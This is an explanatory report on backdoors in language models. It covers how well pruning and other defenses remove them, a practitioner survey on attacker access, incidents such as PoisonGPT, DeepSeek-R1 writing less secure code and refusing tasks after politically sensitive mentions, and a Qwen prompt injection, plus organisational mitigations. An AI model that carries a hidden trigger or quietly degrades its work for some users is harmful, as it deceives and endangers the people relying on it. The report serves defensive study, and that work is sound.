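*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success and a failure of removal. A defense reduced the attack success rate of an older backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 97.1% to 14.4%. At that rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 54% of the time.

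All seven defenses tested against the paper's own backdoor failed. These are presumably the seven defenses the paper describes, which include further safety training, pruning, quantization and BEAT. In tests on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the backdoor preserved the models' usefulness on ordinary tasks. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of 93.9%, but its introduction gives 96.5%.

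### Removing a backdoor by pruning

Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to damage a backdoor more than the model's general abilities, because a model learns a backdoor from few examples and might store it in few places. The table shows their approximate averages. The last column is the score on a general knowledge test, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Backdoor | Part removed | Attack success rate | General knowledge |
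|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | None | 21% | 58% |
| The same | Half of the attention heads | 10% | 43% to 45% |
| The same | Half of the MLP layers | 7% | 43% to 45% |
| The same | Half of all individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Hostile tone | None | 46% | 58% |
| The same | Half of the heads or layers | 26% | 44% |
| The same | 90% | 61% to 81% | 24% |

(Attention heads are the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately.)

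None of these repairs left a model that a company would want to use. The damage may also explain part of the fall in compliance, because a damaged model is less able to write a usable answer to a harmful request. The measured rise in hostile tone came when the models scored no better than guessing, so the language model that judged their tone may have mistaken nonsense for hostility.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for tokens that make a model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then prune only the neurons most responsible for this. On six open-weight models, pruning 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, for example from 60% to below 3%. The models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

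This is the best result for pruning, but the search assumes that the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. Other backdoors may rely on more of the components that produce normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger planted during pre-training switches the output language. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two groups, was 0.18 to 0.43. Two groups of 20 heads with that overlap would share 6 to 12 heads. Removing the trigger's heads would therefore also remove some that the model uses for ordinary text.

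### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access | Cost | Size of tested models | Known or likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 510 outputs, then scoring; no training | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Missed 5 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors; variable triggers |
| Trying single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model; known harm | About 3.6 million answers | 1 to 70 billion | Longer triggers; models with many jailbreaks |
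| Linear probes | Activations | Very little per input | Sleeper agent models | Backdoors unlike the texts used to build the probe |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations and a clean public model | A short training run | Mostly about 7 billion | No test prompt close to the trigger |
| BEAT | Output probabilities | Extra processing for each message | Up to 70 billion, if among Zhang and colleagues' seven defenses | Apparently the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues |
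| *Chain-of-Scrutiny* | Text only | Longer answers | Aimed at closed commercial models | Backdoors that alter the reasoning |
| General pruning (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights | Large loss of ability | 1 to 70 billion | Hostile-tone backdoor |
| Targeted pruning (Li and colleagues) | Weights | A search, then 3% less performance | Six models, including two with 7 billion | Probably backdoors with other aims |

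Some developers test their models by using another language model to question them and look for hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues mention this approach and note that some altered models reveal the alteration when questioned in the right way. The approach needs only the tested model's outputs and could work on a model of any size, but if a model reveals nothing, that is only weak evidence that it is unaltered.

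### Checking whether a removal worked

All of the attack success rates above come from researchers who knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A company that suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model can't measure this rate because it doesn't know the trigger. In the company's tests, the model will behave normally before and after an attempted repair, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

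Testing a model on more ordinary prompts doesn't rule out a backdoor. If 10,000 such prompts produce no harmful output, a company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar prompts would. But that estimate doesn't cover the attacker's prompts, which contain the trigger. Provoking the model with unusual prompts can also mislead testers. In "Sleeper Agents", adversarial training with such prompts sometimes left backdoors better hidden.

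The company could reconstruct a likely trigger with a scanner and check whether it still works after the repair. This is much better than nothing, but a repair can disable the reconstructed trigger and leave the real one working, as Yao found with a pruned image model. Testing with the real trigger can also give a false result if the trigger is in the wrong place. In one of Li and colleagues' models, a trigger worked on 33 of 50 harmful requests when placed at the beginning but on only 9 when placed at the end, although they conclude that position hardly matters.

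A company could also plant a harmless backdoor, apply the repair and check whether the backdoor disappears. The result would apply to the attacker's backdoor only if both respond to the repair in the same way, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. Zhang and colleagues' defenses nearly removed an older backdoor but failed against a newer one in models of the same kind. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, removing half of a model's MLP layers cut the success of one backdoor by two thirds and that of another by less than half. A company that used the first backdoor as its test would have overestimated how well it had removed the second.

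## What practitioners report and what has been found in deployed systems

A deployed system's exposure to backdoors depends on who can change its training data, supply its model and send it inputs. Companies seldom publish this information, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on such systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024).

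### A survey of who has access

The researchers ran an anonymous online survey from April to July 2023. Each participant answered for one project and reported whether outsiders could reach its training data, weights, inputs and outputs. The researchers then compared the answers with the access that six well-studied kinds of attack require.

Two of the six attacks, poisoning and backdoors, work through the training data. Poisoning here means lowering a model's overall accuracy. Evasion means fooling a finished model with adversarial examples. In model stealing, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to build a copy. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference reveals more general facts about that data.

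| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Participants whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion by someone who has the model | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion by someone who does not | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

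Every kind of attack was possible against some participants' systems, but only about 13 of the 271 gave outsiders the access needed for a backdoor. In a random sample of this size, that would put the true share between 3% and 8%.

The 4.7% covers only outsiders who can reach the final training set directly. It excludes employees and clients, whom the survey counted separately, and cases where an attacker changes data before the company collects it. Among participants who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. Some public sources are hard to tamper with, such as government statistics, which few people can edit.

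The figure also leaves out attackers who supply the model. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned other people's models, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. Most (88.8%) also used open-source code, which is the third route for an attack.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is realistic. For comparison, they used a review of 32 backdoor papers, 20 of which had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants took that much of their data from public sources. About 30% took none, and 20.4% took some but less than a tenth. Even these figures overstate how much data an attacker could alter, because an attacker could rarely alter all the data a company takes from public sources. However, a company that takes only 1% of its text from the web might still collect the 250 documents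 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

In the survey, 35.8% of participants needed results in real time, and only 11% said time did not matter at all. A defense that filters inputs at run time by querying the model several times for each one would be too slow for many of them.

Participants who knew more about security did not restrict access more than the others. Those with more AI experience used somewhat less public data, but the correlation was weak (about −0.23). Companies may therefore keep their data closed mainly for commercial reasons, and might open it again if their business changed.

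### Who answered

The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter and online communities of machine learning engineers, and did not pay them. About three quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. A third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28% for companies with more than 1,000. About half had models in production, while others were still developing them or considering possible uses.

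Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about six percentage points, but this assumes a random sample, and the participants volunteered. Seventy left some questions unanswered, perhaps because the answers were confidential. Participants could also report only the access they knew about, so someone who did not know that a supplier had bought images from a website would have reported the data as closed.

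The survey excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that build products on closed commercial models, whose training they cannot check. It also took place in 2023, before many companies gave language models access to their files and email, so today's systems may be exposed in ways that the participants' systems were not.

### What real attackers have done

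Access makes an attack possible, but attackers also need a reason to prefer it to something easier. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked at what attackers do to working systems. (A gradient tells an attacker how to change each part of an input to move a model's output in the desired direction.)

One case study, written with a Facebook employee, describes how the company stops spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behavior unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer often can't tell which layer caught them. If someone planted a backdoor in the fourth layer's model, a post with the trigger would still have to get past the other three.

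For another case study, the researchers examined web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, or writing the company's name in another style. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they add that only the attackers could say for certain.

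They also analysed a contest in which participants altered ten such pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent only 320 queries, but two people worked on the problem until the last of the contest's 42 days. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Researchers who measure effort by queries would rate the winners' attack as easier, although it took far more work. Measuring effort by poisoning rate has the same weakness.

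All these cases concern evasion, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. They do show that attackers use easy methods when those work. The phishing study also started from pages with uncertain detector scores. It would therefore have missed pages that the detector confidently misclassified, including most pages with a backdoor trigger, because a backdoored model usually assigns high confidence to the attacker's chosen output.

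### Protecting the system around the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not try to make their models resist attacks. Resistant models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a company can often stop the attacker by other means.

They support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a defense takes away and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the defended model handles an attack like any other input. If all mistakes cost the same, the defense pays only when

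z < p · A

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a defense can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%, and still be worthwhile for the company. Counting the extra cost of training would raise this minimum accuracy.

By the same calculation, some backdoor defenses would rarely be worth using. Abad and colleagues tested the defense PDB on small colour images and found that it lowered accuracy on clean data from 79.9% to 71.6%. That 8.3-point loss would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of all inputs contained a trigger, which hardly any operator would expect.

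The usual reply is that errors caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones. In an example from Raff and colleagues, someone who receives a loan through an honest error may pay it back, or a court may make them, but a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attacker costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, PDB would break even when about one input in 8,600 contained a trigger. The real threshold would be higher, because PDB did not stop every attack and because p has to allow for the likelihood that the model has no backdoor. Grosse and colleagues respond similarly to their own low percentages, arguing that even if only a few companies meet the conditions researchers assume, those companies still need a defense.

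The argument therefore depends on how much harm the worst error could do. An online shop whose worst error is recommending the wrong shoes can ignore backdoors. A bank or a power station can't dismiss them just because they are rare, but it may still do better to limit the damage from a single wrong output than to accept a less accurate model.

Raff and colleagues suggest several measures outside the model. They propose that companies digitally sign each training example together with its label, which would reveal any later change to either. An attacker would then have to alter examples before the company signs them or get hired to label data, and could affect only new examples. The company could then return to an earlier version of the data that it trusts. Having several people label each example makes a dishonest labeller easier to catch.

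Their other measures were designed to counter evasion attacks and help less against backdoors. They recommend checking a random sample of the model's outputs by hand. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, someone who checks 1,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a triggered one. They also recommend regular retraining so that an attack built for the old model stops working, but retraining on the same poisoned data would plant the backdoor again.

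They rate data poisoning, in which they include backdoors, as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, regardless of what the attacker knows. This is their judgement, not a measurement. One reason they give is that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. That reason is weaker for attacks that need only a few hundred documents, and it does not apply to an attacker who publishes a model.

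### Sorting the incidents

Reports of "poisoned" or "backdoored" AI systems describe at least four different problems, each of which needs a different defense. Only one is a learned backdoor like those in the experiments. Another is ordinary malware inside a model file. A third is untriggered manipulation, in which someone changes what a model has learned and everyone who asks gets the altered answer. The fourth is a weakness that nobody introduced on purpose.

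Security companies have reported files on Hugging Face that contain harmful programs. Many older model files use pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Files with harmful programs are malware, so counting them doesn't show how many models have backdoors.

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone might spread an altered language model. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Hugging Face disabled the page after they announced what they had done.

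This was a demonstration, not an attack. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not mention the false fact. The model had no separate trigger, since anyone who asked about the moon landing could get the wrong answer. This makes it a case of untriggered manipulation, though the researchers changed the weights directly instead of the training data.

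Huynh and Hardouin also claim that standard tests can hardly detect such an edit. They cite the edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, which differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. That test would not be expected to reveal a mistake about the moon, so the result shows little about better-chosen tests. Their employer, Mithril Security, was preparing to release a tool for tracing where models come from.

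Some now describe the PoisonGPT demonstration as a real attack. AISLE, the security company that tested backdoors in coding models, writes that the threat "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as its example.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a case that looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details unrelated to the code, such as who the customer was and where it was based. It tried 121 versions of these details and ran every task five times with each version. A second language model rated the security of the code, and its ratings matched a human expert's in 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

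When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The widely repeated figure of "up to 50%" comes from this comparison and is a relative increase. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, 27.2% is 68 out of 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of this size in about three comparisons out of a hundred. CrowdStrike tried 120 versions besides the baseline, so a single result like this is weak evidence. The wider pattern is more convincing, because the company reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program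 in detail.

CrowdStrike cannot tell why this happens but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content also led it to associate certain words with something bad, which affected unrelated work. If so, the insecure code is an unplanned weakness, much like the natural trojans in image classifiers. The refusals may well be deliberate, but users can see them, and most developers train their models to refuse some requests.

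Worse code is just as bad for someone at a Tibetan organisation whether or not anyone intended it, but intent matters for an investigation. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, there is no attacker to find, and checking the model file's origin would show nothing wrong.

Some people have tried to influence AI systems by publishing text online for them to find. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known tester of chatbots, got the Chinese model Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics with a phrase he had planted online. Some observers described this as poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, said the model had used a search tool that led it to Pliny's page and the lyrics, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*.

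Simonovich called this indirect prompt injection, an attack through text that a model reads while doing a task. The model has not changed. He added that the same pages could poison a model if a developer later trained it on them. An investigator could tell the two apart by turning off the search tool and trying the phrase again. If it still worked, the model would probably have learned it. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes this kind of seeding as data poisoning, but Pliny also plants such phrases, so someone else needs to test the claim.

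Anyone who fills the web with propaganda, hoping AI developers will collect it, would be manipulating training data in the ordinary sense. This would create a backdoor only if the model repeated the propaganda in response to a trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

| Case | Who did it | Kind | Did the model learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | Attackers or testers | Malware | No |
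| PoisonGPT | Researchers, as a demonstration | Untriggered manipulation | Researchers edited it in |
| Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 | Probably nobody on purpose | Unplanned weakness | Yes |
| Qwen and the song lyrics | A tester of chatbots | Prompt injection, according to Simonovich | Apparently not |

None of these is a confirmed case of an attacker using a learned backdoor against a deployed system. A few brief web searches in October 2026 found no other candidate, but they cannot rule one out. Raff and colleagues searched more systematically, starting from a public list of real attacks kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. They found no case of poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system. They excluded attacks carried out entirely by hand, such as the 2016 attack in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages.

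Grosse and colleagues, however, mention that an earlier survey of theirs found cases of poisoning in practice. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because people may report attacks in an anonymous survey that their employers never made public, and poisoning doesn't always involve a trigger.

### How much the lack of cases proves

A backdoor becomes a confirmed public case only if someone looks for it, finds it, shows that it was deliberate and publishes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators closely examine 5% of all backdoored systems, find the backdoor in half of those, and prove intent in half of the cases they find, and that 40% of the victims in proven cases publish. The chance that any one backdoor becomes known is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5%. If attackers had backdoored 100 systems, there would be a 61% chance of no public cases. With about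 600 backdoored systems, that chance would fall to about 5%, and the absence of public cases would be surprising.

Few organisations probably look for backdoors. Tools for examining language models are new, and Microsoft presented its scanner only in February 2026. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread evenly around 50, which suggests that most participants did not know, and the researchers judged the answers unusable.

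Proving intent may be even harder. Khaddaj and colleagues showed with pictures of cats in hats that the same data can come from an attacker or an innocent contributor. CrowdStrike had the complete weights of DeepSeek-R1 and could run unlimited tests, but could not establish why the model's code got worse. Without a confession, stolen documents or a record of who changed a file, an investigator may never be able to confirm a suspicion.

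Public incident databases don't settle the question either, because they depend on what people report and mix attacks with demonstrations such as PoisonGPT. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If criminals were regularly using backdoors to empty bank accounts or get past face recognition, the losses would lead to investigations, and some of these would probably uncover the backdoors. But a backdoor could easily go unnoticed if an attacker used it only twice a year against a chosen victim, or had planted it but not yet used it.

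People keep finding model files that contain malware but not backdoored models, although attackers have the same opportunity to publish both. One reason may be that malware is easier to detect, because scanners can recognise the harmful program and its code shows what the attacker intended. Attackers may also prefer malware because it gives them control of a computer at once, without waiting for anyone to deploy the model. The cases that Apruzzese and colleagues describe make the second explanation plausible, but neither can be ruled out.

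### What organisations can do in practice

An organisation that can't reliably detect backdoors can still limit what they do or make them harder to deliver. The table shows which step of an attack each measure blocks.

| Measure | Step it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who published a model | An impostor offers an altered copy | A dishonest publisher, or a stolen account |
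| Signed model files | Someone alters the file after release | A backdoor that was there at release |
| Signed data and labels | Someone alters stored training data | Poison that the company itself collected |
| File formats that hold only data | Malware runs when the file is opened | Every learned backdoor |
| Testing in the intended setting | A weakness reaches users | A trigger that the tests do not contain |
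| Limited permissions for agents | A wrong output causes harm | Harm within the permitted tasks |

Users could have avoided PoisonGPT by checking the publisher's name. Huynh and Hardouin point out that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload models under its name, so their imitation relied on users not noticing a missing letter in that name. A signature also works for copies on other websites. It proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show how the model behaves.

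A stronger check would connect the weights to the data and code that produced them. Others can't confirm this connection by repeating the training, even if everything is published. Huynh and Hardouin explain that small random differences between processors and programs make it practically impossible to get exactly the same weights twice, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. They propose using special hardware to certify which data and code went into a model, but somebody would still have to examine the data.

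Safe file formats protect against malware in a weights file, but not against backdoors the model has learned. The safetensors format, for instance, stores a model's weights and a short description of them, with no code to run. Accepting only such files may even do harm if a company's staff conclude that the models are therefore safe to use.

CrowdStrike recommends that companies test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general tests are not enough. Such testing would give an organisation in Tibet a fair chance of noticing the problem with DeepSeek-R1, since its prompts would contain the words that cause it, but the same test would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

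Limited permissions act on the last step of an attack, when the model's output does harm, and they work even if nobody knows about the backdoor. The backdoor of Hu and colleagues requires an agent to download the attacker's program, which the agent can't do if it can connect only to a short list of approved sites. An operator could stop the chatbot of Wen and colleagues from emailing conversations to the attacker by letting it send messages only to known addresses. The same limits help against prompt injection, so a company can justify the expense even if it doubts that backdoors are a threat.

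Permissions can't prevent harm that looks like the agent's normal work. A coding model has to be allowed to write code, and it needs no further permission to write insecure code. The company then depends on people or programs to review the code before anyone uses it, as they should with code from any source.

There is little evidence on how many organisations take these measures. Some makers of public image collections added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, but the newer collections had none. Grosse and colleagues did not ask whether companies verify the software they download, but suggest studying this. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a 2021 study of mobile apps with machine learning found that 41% did nothing to protect their models. These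 figures are several years old, and neither covers signed model files or permissions for agents.
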